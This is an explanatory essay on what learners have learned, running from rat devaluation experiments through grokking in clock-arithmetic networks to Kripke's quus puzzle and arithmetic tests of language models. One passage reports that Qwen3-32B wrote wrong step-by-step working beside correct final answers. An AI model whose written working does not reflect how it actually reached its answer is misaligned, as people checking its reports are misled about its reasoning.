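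Balleine and colleagues' own experiment shows that a test that provides the reward can mislead. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and for one session the reward was sugar water. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, right after that session. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without reward the next day, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats with the aversion performed the second one less. When both groups could later earn sugar water again, they started at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion quickly cut down on both actions. A researcher who ran only this later test might have concluded that both actions depended on the value of the sugar water from the start.

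The first action may have failed the reward-free test because the rats didn't yet know that they disliked the sugar water. Balleine and colleagues favour the view that illness changes how a food will taste, but that an animal often has to taste it again to find this out. Someone who got food poisoning from a dish may order it again a month later and discover at the first mouthful that it revolts them. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately after drinking the sugar water. Half of them then tasted it again before the test, while the rest got plain water. The rats that had tasted it again performed the first action less than the other rats did, but the two groups didn't differ on the second action.

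So an animal that keeps working for a spoiled reward isn't necessarily acting from habit, since it may not have learned that the reward is spoiled. A drop in responding can also be misleading. Balleine and colleagues suspect that rats perform the action closest to the reward less often because the signals associated with the sugar water lose their power to excite them. If so, the rats needn't be taking account of what the action will bring.

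### How practice changes the result

In 1982 Adams reported that the effect of devaluation depends on how much the rats have practiced. Rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses pressed less after he gave them an aversion to it. Rats that had earned it with 500 presses and were given the same aversion went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. The usual interpretation is that the presses were goal-directed at first and that long practice, or overtraining, turned them into a habit.

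Whether a rat forms a habit depends on how it earns food as well as how much it practices. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats that got more food the more they pressed with rats for which food became available only at intervals, so that pressing faster gained them little. After the food was devalued, the first group pressed less but the second did not, probably because food at intervals gives a rat much less opportunity to notice that its pressing makes a difference. Giving rats amphetamine before training can also produce habits after little practice.

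Researchers have found it difficult to repeat the overtraining result with people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) note that numerous studies have induced habits in rats by overtraining, but report five failed attempts to do so in humans. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three more experiments, which changed the action's effect instead of the reward's value. Participants learned that pressing a key made a reward more likely. Then the experimenters changed the rule so that pressing made the reward less likely. People who had practised for three days reduced their pressing as much as people who had practised less.

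People clearly have habits, since they sometimes type an old password a week after changing it. Three days in a laboratory may be too short to form a habit, or an obvious change in the rules may make people stop and think. Researchers can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they haven't really made the outcome worthless, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. A participant who has eaten plenty of chocolate but would still enjoy another piece has a good reason to keep pressing the key that delivers it.

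Given these results, the length of training is a poor guide to whether an action is a habit. A researcher has to test the action itself and check separately that the learner now values the outcome differently.

### Dickinson's two conditions and Newell's definition

The two requirements in the definition of goal-directed action come from this work. Dickinson and his colleagues call them the belief condition (the animal acts because it knows what the action brings about) and the desire condition (it acts because it currently wants that outcome). Devaluation tests the desire condition. Experimenters can test the belief condition by changing what the action does, for instance by delivering food just as often whether or not the rat presses the lever. If the rat presses because it knows the effect, it should press less once it has had time to notice the change.

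Behaviour can look purposeful and still fail the belief condition. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger arranged for a food bowl to move away from chicks twice as fast as they ran towards it, and to come towards them when they ran away. The chicks could have reached the food by running away from it, but they kept chasing the bowl. They presumably wanted the food, but their running didn't depend on what it achieved.

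The door robot trivially fails the desire condition because its input contains no information about whether anything behind the door is worth fetching. Networks that play games such as CoinRun and Sokoban are better test subjects.

Also in 1982, the computer scientist Allen Newell defined knowledge in terms of goals in *The Knowledge Level*. He assumed that an agent chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals, and defined its knowledge as whatever an observer has to ascribe to it to work out its behaviour on that assumption. For example, if a man who wants to catch a train leaves his house every morning and turns left towards the station, we ascribe to him the knowledge that the station is on the left. The definition does not require this knowledge to take any particular form inside him.

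Newell's definition fits the late-fed rats well. Their runs on day 12 make sense if they wanted the food and knew the way, and are hard to explain if they didn't know it. But the definition doesn't distinguish between Adams's two groups while the food is still good, because an observer can say of every rat that it wants food and knows that the lever brings it. Dickinson's conditions distinguish the groups even then, because they concern what the pressing depends on, although it takes a later test to find out what that is.

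Once the food is nasty, someone who follows Newell has to describe the overtrained rats differently. Perhaps the rats want to press the lever for its own sake, or have forgotten what it does. It seems more natural to say that knowledge and goals don't explain the pressing. Newell allowed for that answer, since he thought descriptions of an agent in terms of its knowledge were never complete.

Newell's approach and Dickinson's will usually agree about an agent that has been observed in enough different situations, including ones in which its rewards lose their value. But Newell's definition would allow a vast lookup table to have knowledge, as long as its entries led to sensible choices whatever the agent wanted. Dickinson's conditions are about causes inside the animal, and behaviour can support a claim about those causes without quite proving it. This is the earlier disagreement about whether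 reliable success is enough, with goals now included in what counts as success.

### Stored values and recalculated values

A simple calculation shows how two learners can behave identically until a reward loses its value. Suppose that lever A delivers pellets and lever B delivers sugar water. One learner keeps a single number for each lever, which records how good the results of pressing it have been. After each press it adjusts the number a little:

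new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value).

After long training, the learner's stored values are 10 for A and 6 for B, so it presses A. The pellets then become worthless while the levers are out of reach. Because the learner hasn't pressed a lever since, its stored value for A is still 10, and it presses A again when the levers return.

Another learner stores what each lever produces and, separately, what each product is worth. It works out a lever's value only when it has to choose:

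value of a lever = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its current worth).

Lever A produces pellets every time, and pellets are now worth 0, so the value of A is 1 × 0 = 0. The value of B is 1 × 6 = 6, so this learner presses B on its first choice. Computer scientists call learning with stored values *model-free* and recalculating them from outcomes *model-based*.

The details of the test matter because even the learner with stored values eventually changes levers. With the same numbers, each press of A that earns nothing lowers its stored value, from 10 to 9, then 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9. After five presses A's value is below B's, and the learner switches because pressing A no longer earns anything, not because it knows anything about pellets. A control group whose food is still good would show the same decline, so experimenters compare the groups and focus on the earliest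 responses. If A instead kept delivering pellets that now counted as −10, its stored value would fall to 8, 6.2 and 4.6, and the learner would switch after only three presses.

Recalculation adapts to changes faster than stored values do, but it takes more computation. A maze with fourteen junctions and two ways to turn at each has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible sequences of turns. A stored value at each junction lets an animal choose a turn without looking further ahead, provided nothing has changed.

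### When the routes change

There is a compromise between storing values and recalculating everything. In 1993 the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed what he called the successor representation. The learner stores, for each state it can be in, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state *s* is then

V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s′*) R(*s′*),

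where M(*s*, *s′*) is the expected number of visits to *s′* after *s*, R(*s′*) is what *s′* is currently worth, and the sum runs over all the states *s′*. The learner does not have to think through the journey step by step, because M already records where it usually ends up.

This learner passes the devaluation test because it has stored the expectation that pressing A leads to pellets. When pellets become worthless, R falls to 0 for the place where it eats them, the value of A falls as a result, and the learner presses B straight away. It would probably also behave like Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats, since it can learn which places tend to follow which by wandering through a maze without food.

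This learner fails if the routes change instead. Suppose the pellets are worth 10 again and the sugar water 6. This time, pressing A opens a left corridor that leads to the pellets, and pressing B opens a right corridor that leads to the sugar water. The experimenter then swaps the food and puts the learner directly into each corridor, without letting it near the levers. The learner updates what it expects from each corridor. But it has not pressed a lever since the swap, so it still expects pellets after pressing A. It presses A and gets the sugar water. A learner that stores each step separately can combine "A opens the left corridor" with "the left corridor now leads to sugar water", and will press B.

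The learner with the successor representation therefore satisfies the desire condition completely but the belief condition only in part. It acts on knowledge of what its actions bring about, but it cannot revise that knowledge by reasoning from a change further along the route. Devaluation alone cannot reveal this limit, so a researcher also has to change the routes, roughly as Tolman did when he blocked the familiar path. The evidence that rats can work out a new route on that kind of test is poor.

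People do better, though not perfectly. In 2017 Momennejad, Russek and colleagues had volunteers learn short sequences of states that led to rewards, then changed either the rewards or the connections between the states. The volunteers adjusted to both changes, but better to new rewards than to new connections. A learner that fully recalculated would have adjusted equally well to both, and one that relied only on a successor representation would not have adjusted to the new connections at all. People therefore probably use some mixture of the two methods.

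## Clock arithmetic: a small network goes from stored answers to a general method

Psychologists have to infer what a rat has learned by watching its behavior. With a small neural network, researchers can also read every weight and remove parts to see what changes. They have done this thoroughly with networks that learn clock arithmetic.

On an ordinary clock, the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. One adds two numbers, divides by 113 and keeps the remainder. For example, 110 + 5 is 115, which leaves a remainder of 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough for researchers to test a network on all of them.

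Suppose researchers train a network on a random 60% of the pairs, about 7,661, and hold out the other 5,108. A lookup table of the training answers has no entries for the held-out pairs, so random guesses would get one in 113 of them right, or about 0.9%. But a much higher score would not be enough to show that a network can add. With one extra rule, that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, the table could supply the answer to 5 + 110 from a stored answer to 110 + 5, and its score on the held-out pairs would rise to about 60%.

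The network also receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

### A long delay before the network generalises

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) to fill in tables like this one. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right in fewer than 1,000 training steps. It barely improved on the held-out cases until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to do equally well on them. The researchers called this delayed improvement "grokking".

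The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. In another task, when the network had 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the time it needed to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, scores on training and held-out cases tended to rise together. But for some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its training cases and never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

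As Freeborn recounts, early theory predicted that a network with far more weights than examples would mostly memorise and do badly on new cases. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels had already counted against this prediction, and grokking does too. Power and colleagues' network had about 400,000 weights, more than eighty for every training example in the division run. It had ample room to store the answers, and apparently did so at first, but it eventually generalised. So a network's capacity to memorise its training data is poor evidence that it did nothing else.

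### Numbers as rotations

A high score on held-out pairs shows that a network has found some regularity, but not which one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs, and found that it represents numbers as rotations.

On a clock with 113 hours, each hour is a turn of 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 110 is a turn of 350.4 degrees, and 5 is a turn of 15.9 degrees. Together they make 366.4 degrees, which is 6.4 degrees past a full circle, at the position of 2. Because a full turn ends where it started, the network can find the remainder by adding turns, without dividing.

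The network does this with sines and cosines. It first turns each number *a* into the pair cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which locate a point on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets how far round the circle each hour goes. The middle of the network then combines the two numbers by means of the school identities

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

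Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* with a weighted sum of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) over several values of *k*. Each cosine is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

One circle would work in principle, but the correct answer would win by very little. On the circle with *k* = 14, 2 and 10 are neighbours, so for 110 + 5 the right answer, 2, scores 1 and the wrong answer 10 scores 0.998. On the circle with *k* = 35 they are almost opposite, and 10 scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and 10 would score about 1.4. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of circles to a kind of lottery among features present in the random starting weights.

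Regular patterns in a network's activity could be a by-product with no effect on its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the five circles affected the answers. When they removed the components of the output that belonged to the circles, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else instead, performance improved slightly. This is strong evidence that the answers come from the circles, and it suggests that the rest was mostly noise or remnants of memorised answers.

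Knowing the method also let the researchers look for it earlier in training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and did not use the five circles. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the circles, while its performance on held-out pairs stayed poor. The held-out score rose sharply only after that, as the memorised answers faded. The general method had therefore been forming for thousands of passes without any visible effect on the held-out score. Tolman and Honzik's rats had also learned more than their performance showed, but this was because they lacked a motive, whereas the network's memorised answers interfered with the general method.

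### What weight decay contributes

Most of these networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. A weight stays large only if the training error keeps pushing it back up. Nanda and colleagues use this to explain grokking. Once the network has memorised the training pairs, the error is close to zero, and the circles can produce the same answers with smaller weights than the memorised solution needs. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards the circles. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar penalty.

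Freeborn repeated the experiment in 2026 with a two-layer transformer, weight decay and 60% of the pairs. His network also mastered the training pairs quickly, but it did badly on the held-out pairs for a long time before improving sharply to nearly perfect accuracy. Citing Power and colleagues, he adds that such a system memorises indefinitely without weight decay. But they write in their appendix that they used no weight decay in the division run, to show how late generalisation can begin.

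Later work suggests that weight decay can help greatly but is not strictly necessary. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tried eight strengths of it on addition modulo 97, with ten runs each. At the two weakest settings no run generalised. At the four middle settings every run did, and the average time fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 as the decay grew stronger. At the next setting only three runs succeeded, and at the strongest none did. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) obtained the same delayed jump with other penalties, and in one case the usual measure of the weights' size rose even though the network generalised. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes the benefit of weight decay to preventing rounding errors and to stopping training from reducing the error merely by scaling up the weights. *Statistical Vignettes on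 the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues from a simplified model that delayed generalisation can occur with no weight decay at all.

Researchers also disagree about whether a network generalises because it becomes simpler. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measured the complexity of a network learning modular multiplication by how far it could be compressed. Complexity rose while the network memorised and fell sharply as it generalised, whereas a network trained without a penalty on complexity stayed complex and never generalised. But *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) counted how many independent directions the weight matrices use, and found that in all 45 runs this number began to fall only after the held-out score had started to rise. Forcing the network to use few directions from the start did not make it generalise sooner. By that measure, at least, simplification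 looks more like a consequence of finding the general method than its cause.

### Another method with the same answers

Networks with slightly different designs can add correctly in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. One design could adjust how much weight it gave to each input number (a mechanism called attention), and it used the rotations that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock method. The other design had constant attention and used a method they call Pizza.

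The Pizza method also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 2 and 4 and the point halfway between 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3. The point halfway between 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs that add up to 6 have their halfway points on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the pair of opposite slices in which the halfway point falls.

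This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and one circle handles these badly. The network reduces the problem by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of all pairs right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the Clock network got 100%.

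The scores also reveal the difference. For a single circle, the Clock method gives answer *c* a score of

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

while the Pizza method gives it

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The extra factor depends on the difference between the two numbers, which is unrelated to their sum. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

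Whether these are two methods depends on how finely one describes them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that both kinds of network learn shapes from one family, and that the Pizza version is a flattened projection of a more general one. Either way, neither network looks up stored sums. But an examiner who saw only the answers could not tell which method a network was using, and might not suspect that some sums are harder than others for one of the methods.

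### Freeborn's conditions and his two tests

Freeborn uses clock arithmetic as his clearest example of a system that moves from memorising to understanding. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied illustrates what each of his four conditions requires. The network's internal model is the set of circles, in which rotation represents addition, and this model must track the correct sum for each pair of numbers without memorising it.

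Freeborn calls the stable links between the model and its subject bridge principles. Here they are simple conventions: each input symbol stands for a particular number, each output stands for a particular remainder, and the output with the highest score counts as the answer. The designers fixed these conventions, and the network could not have worked them out. Power and colleagues point out that, to a network, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo a prime is indistinguishable from adding modulo one less than that prime, because the two tables differ only in the names of their entries. Without the conventions, the circles would therefore not be a model of addition in particular.

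Finally, the system must be able to derive its answers from the model by a fixed procedure of its own. Information that only an outside analyst can extract does not count. The clock network easily meets this condition because it computes its scores from the circles every time it runs.

Freeborn offers two tests for the condition about memorising. One is whether the system's answers stay the same under changes that should not matter. For example, raising the first number by 1 and lowering the second by 1 should not change the answer, so 110 + 5 can become 111 + 4, then 112 + 3, then 0 + 2. Each answer has 113 such pairs. A lookup table made from 60% of the pairs would give the right answer for about 68 of them and a guess for the rest, while a network that has learned a general method should get all of them right.

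A network's answers can be more stable than the workings that produce them. In a Pizza network, each of these steps changes the difference between the numbers and therefore the scores, even if the right answer still scores highest. As Freeborn acknowledges, someone also has to decide which changes should not matter. For example, giving all the numbers new symbols leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and a person with a list of the new symbols could carry on, but the trained network would fail at once.

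Freeborn has weaker evidence that his network passes than Nanda and colleagues have for theirs. He broke the network's scores for all pairs into regular waves and found that the scores were concentrated on a few frequencies that fit a rule about *a* + *b*. But a complete table of all 12,769 correct answers would also give scores that depend only on *a* + *b*, so part of this pattern follows from the success it is meant to explain. He did not try to reconstruct the network's inner workings in detail or remove parts of them.

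### How long a description the network needs

His other test is whether the system amounts to a shorter description of the data than a list. Choosing one of 113 answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so listing 7,661 answers in an agreed order takes about 52,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" takes a few hundred bits.

Freeborn's network is far longer than the table it is supposed to compress. It has about the same dimensions as Power and colleagues' network, with roughly 400,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits each, the weights take up 12.8 million bits, about 245 times the length of the table. Even at one bit each, they would take up nearly eight times its length. The network therefore fails the test badly if one counts the raw weights.

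The claim therefore has to be about the network's *effective* complexity, meaning how much of all this it needs to give the answers it does. Freeborn describes an effective description length that does not grow in proportion to the number of examples, though he gives no figure for it in bits. The idea is sensible, because if training used 70% of the pairs instead of 60%, the table would need about 8,700 more bits, while the circles would need no more.

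Effective complexity has to be measured by how a system produces its answers. A short description of the answers isn't enough, because the answers in a complete lookup table fit the same short rule as the network's. Deleting an entry from a table loses an answer, but when Nanda and colleagues reduced the activity of their network's 512 middle units to ten combinations, a sine and a cosine for each circle, its error fell by half. When they kept everything except those ten combinations, the network did worse than random guessing. By this standard the network is much simpler than its weights suggest, though nobody can give an exact number of bits.

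### Interpolation or extrapolation

A common view is that neural networks interpolate well between their training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. If so, success on held-out cases might show little more than that the gaps between training examples were small. Freeborn describes a dispute about what "interpolate" and "extrapolate" should mean.

In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun defined interpolation geometrically. A new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With one measurement per example, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With many measurements, almost nothing new falls inside it. If ten examples have 100 unrelated measurements each, a new case has a 9 in 11 chance of falling within their range on any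 one measurement, but only about two chances in a billion of doing so on all 100. Its chance of falling inside the hull is even lower, because the hull fills only part of that region. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that networks working with images and similar data nearly always extrapolate.

François Chollet proposed a different standard in 2019. Photographs of doors, for instance, are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and they vary in comparatively few ways, such as angle, light and shape. One can picture them as lying on a thin, curved surface within the space of all images. If a network learns to flatten this surface, a new photograph may fall between familiar ones on it, which Chollet would call interpolation, even though the photograph lies outside the convex hull of the original images.

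Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, and clock arithmetic shows how. Each pair is entered as two lists of 113 digits, with a single 1 in each list to mark the number. No mixture of other pairs gives exactly 110 in one list and 5 in the other. The same is true of every held-out pair, so they all lie outside the convex hull of the training data, and every correct answer on them is an extrapolation. Inside a network that uses the Clock method, however, 110 and 5 combine into the same rotation as 111 and 4, or 112 and 3. On average, about 67 of the other pairs with that sum were in the training data, so the network scores the possible answers from a position that occurred many times in training.

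Whether the network is interpolating or extrapolating depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its internal activity. The difficult part was learning to arrange 113 unrelated symbols on circles, and neither word describes that well.

### Why Freeborn expects most understanding to be fractured

Freeborn doesn't think most networks do as well as this one. According to his *fractured understanding hypothesis*, deep networks often acquire real understanding, but it tends to consist of many different rules, each of which works only in a limited region of inputs. The networks' internal quantities rarely match the ones people would choose, and a small change in the input can move a network into a region where it behaves quite differently. This would explain why the same system can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones.

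He gives three reasons to expect patchworks. A large network can represent them easily. Training improves a network by small steps, so it is likely to find a set of partial rules before a single general one. And once the partial rules bring the error close to zero, further training changes the network little. He thinks the network avoids a patchwork in clock arithmetic because the subject has a simple structure that the network can represent, and because weight decay keeps changing the network even when the error is close to zero. The runs that generalised without weight decay suggest that this explanation is incomplete.

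He borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it joins independent claims, so that evidence for one doesn't support the others. A network that has only memorised answers is similar, because its correct answer to 110 + 5 is no reason to trust its answer to 60 + 70. Once the network uses the circles to produce both answers, getting one pair right is some evidence that it will get the others right.

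The Pizza networks don't fit this contrast neatly. Each of their circles fails on some pairs, and the network relies on its other circles for those. That makes it a kind of patchwork, although every circle uses the same procedure. A network can therefore be somewhat fractured inside and still get nearly every pair right.

### A finite table and answers without a use

The network has succeeded only on a finite table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, holds that a system knows a subject only if a description of fixed length lets it produce an unlimited number of different correct outputs. A lookup table fails this test because it grows with every answer. A circuit that adds numbers of up to *n* binary digits also fails, since longer numbers need more hardware, and Choi says that it computes without knowing. The clock network is similarly limited, because it has 113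 input symbols, and a clock with 227 hours would require more symbols, more weights and new training.

This verdict is severe, since the network gets essentially every possible case right, and researchers could check this because there are so few cases. But it points to a real difference between the network and a person. Someone who can tell what time it will be in five hours on a twelve-hour clock can usually do the same on a twenty-four-hour one. Ordinary addition, where the numbers have no upper limit, is a harder test of a stored method.

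The network also can't use its answers for anything else. A child who knows that 110 + 5 makes 2 on this clock can work out that going back 5 hours from 2 leads to 110. The network can't take that question as input. Power and colleagues trained on addition and subtraction as separate tasks. An outsider could find the answer by running the network on all 113 first numbers paired with 5 to see which gives 2, but under Freeborn's condition the outsider would have derived it, not the network.

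The network also doesn't add in pursuit of a goal. Like the door robot, it receives no information about the value of success, so an experimenter has nothing to devalue.

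## Ordinary addition: which rule a language model has learned

Researchers could check the clock-arithmetic network on every possible sum. Nobody can do this for ordinary addition, because there is no largest number. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, building on Ludwig Wittgenstein, used an example to show how much this leaves open. A pupil has done many sums but has never added a number as large as 57. Her teacher asks for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because what she has meant by "plus" all along is a different operation, *quus*:

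x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd meaning that matches all her past counting. She might also say that she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Kripke replied that what a person would say includes her mistakes. A pupil who regularly forgets to carry would say that 68 + 57 is 115, but she may still mean plus and be getting it wrong. On Kripke's own solution, 125 is correct because other people accept it and would correct a pupil who said 5.

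The puzzle makes "similar situations" hard to identify, because we have to know which rule the pupil follows before we can say which new sums resemble the old ones. The sum 68 + 57 is just another sum if she means plus, but a new kind of case if she means quus. This is Goodman's difficulty again. A tester who draws held-out sums from the same range as the training sums will pick only sums on which the two rules agree.

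One sum with larger numbers would distinguish quus from plus, but other rules might agree with plus up to a million or a trillion. Nobody seriously suspects a person of following such a rule, partly because plus is much shorter to state. The suspicion is more reasonable for neural networks, because their success sometimes stops near the edge of their training data.

### Rules of thumb for small numbers

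Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested four language models with between about 6 and 70 billion weights. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300 and all four arithmetic operations. They kept only problems whose answer was a single token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes. This limited answers to at most 1,000 for the two Llama 3 models and 520 for the other two. The models had to answer without writing out any working.

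To find which parts of a model affected its answer, the researchers recorded its activity on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and then ran it on another, such as 226 − 68. During the second run, they replaced one part's activity with the recorded activity and checked whether the answer shifted from 158 towards 38. They repeated this for single neurons, the units that make up a layer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to account for most of the model's success.

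Many of these neurons follow a rule that a person can recognise. One becomes active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to the last digit of a number, to its remainder after division by a small number, or to two numbers that are equal. A program compared each important neuron with a list of such rules. It counted a match if at least 60% of the problems a rule covers were among those that affected the neuron most, and it found a match for 91% of the neurons.

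Rules like these can work together on Kripke's sum, 68 + 57. Suppose one rule adds a point to every answer between 120 and 130, which requires only a rough idea of how big 68 and 57 are. Another adds a point to every answer that ends in 5, which requires only the last digits, 8 and 7. Then 125 gets two points, while 127 gets one for its size, and 115 and the sceptic's 5 each get one for their last digit. The model answers 125 without carrying a 1. The real network uses many more rules, with unequal weights.

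Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the rules affect the answers. When they silenced all the neurons that matched one rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but together those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer. So the errors came mainly from rules that were badly weighted or did not always apply when they should, rather than from too few rules.

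This solution differs from the clock network's, which handles every pair with one procedure. It looks much like what Freeborn calls fractured understanding, and it falls between a lookup table and a general method, since a rule about last digits covers thousands of sums that may not have been in the model's training data. But researchers compiled the list of rules by looking for patterns that made sense to them. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Their findings also stop at 1,000, so we cannot tell from them whether the model can add beyond that point.

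### Longer numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) turn Kripke's puzzle into a set of tests for language models. They argue that success on held-out cases, even cases slightly outside the training range, only adds items to a finite list. They therefore ask whether a model can form a general rule (abstraction) and keep applying a procedure to its own results for as long as a problem requires (recursion).

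Some of the experiments trained models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. Lucie-7B, which has seven billion weights, was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and got 98.6% of new sums in that range right. It got 13.6% right with numbers of 31 or 32 digits, and 2.3% with 33 or 34.

Random slips alone would not produce such a fall. If a learner gets each column right with probability *q*, and slips in different columns are independent, it gets a sum of *n* columns right with probability *qⁿ*. A learner with Lucie's score on numbers of up to 30 digits should then get roughly 97% of 32-digit sums right. Something must change at the edge of the training range, but it isn't a change to quus. Quus gives a definite answer beyond the boundary, and a model that goes wrong there need not be following any rule.

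The model may have failed because it lost track of which digit belongs to which column. When Barman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers of up to 20 digits, it got none of the longer sums right. They trained it again with a signal that marked each digit's column but gave no help with adding or carrying. It then got 73% of sums right with one or two extra digits, and 34% with three or four. So the failure came at least partly from misreading long numbers. Barman and colleagues accept that lengthening the numbers tests both reading and adding.

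### Finding a formula and using it

To test abstraction, Barman and colleagues used 214 pairs of school problems. In one, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model receives labels for the quantities (*a* = 16, *b* = 3, *c* = 4, *d* = 2) and must produce the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It must then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest at $17 each. The correct answer is 205 × 17, or $3,485.

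Given the second problem of each pair on its own, Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. By way of their formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%, respectively. A test of final answers would have missed nearly all of this second difference between the models.

Larger numbers lowered accuracy much more. On the 191 problems where Qwen3-32B had found the right formula, it got 181 answers right with the ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had thirteen digits. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy over all the pairs fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still found more than 85% of the formulas. The formulas probably did not cause these drops. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the labelled thirteen-digit numbers and did not ask it to use a formula, it got 45.3% of all the problems right, compared with 43.5% with its formula. A person without a calculator would also find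 it much easier to write down (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* than to work it out for thirteen-digit numbers.

### A right answer beside wrong working

The test of recursion comes closest to Kripke's puzzle because its prompt includes the rule. The model must add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, write down the result digit, remove the last digits and repeat, recording every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right and 39 of 100 sums with 35 digits. If slips were independent, 90% accuracy at five digits would become 0.9⁷, or 48%, at 35, so its decline is close to what accumulating slips would produce. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, whereas independent slips would have left it at about 25%.

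The written steps, however, are evidence against explaining the errors as slips. Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but only 49.4% of its carries were right, about what it would have scored by writing the same carry every time. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a result digit of 0 at every step and then gave the correct total, 96,460, although its written steps would have led to 100,000. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums had correct working.

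So the model did not get most of its answers from the rule in the prompt. It may have used its usual method, like a pupil who is told to practise a new layout but adds in her head and then fills in the boxes haphazardly. The experiment is good evidence that the model failed to follow the rule it was given, but much weaker evidence that it has no rule of its own for addition.

Barman and colleagues found a similar gap in geometry. They gave each model a rule, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and asked it to show its working and answer yes or no. One model, OLMo-2-32B, answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, but only 17.6% with sound working. Since half the correct answers were "yes", guessing would have scored about 50%.

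They conclude that the ten models they tested have not fully learned to use abstraction or recursion. The results support this for those models, which were openly available, had at most 70 billion weights and worked without a calculator. The Qwen3 models also ran without their "thinking" mode, which lets them reason at length before answering. The tests can't answer Kripke's sceptic, because 214 problems and a few lengths of number are also a finite list. They are more useful for locating a failure, because they score the formula, the calculation and the written steps separately.

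### Missing rules and misapplied ones

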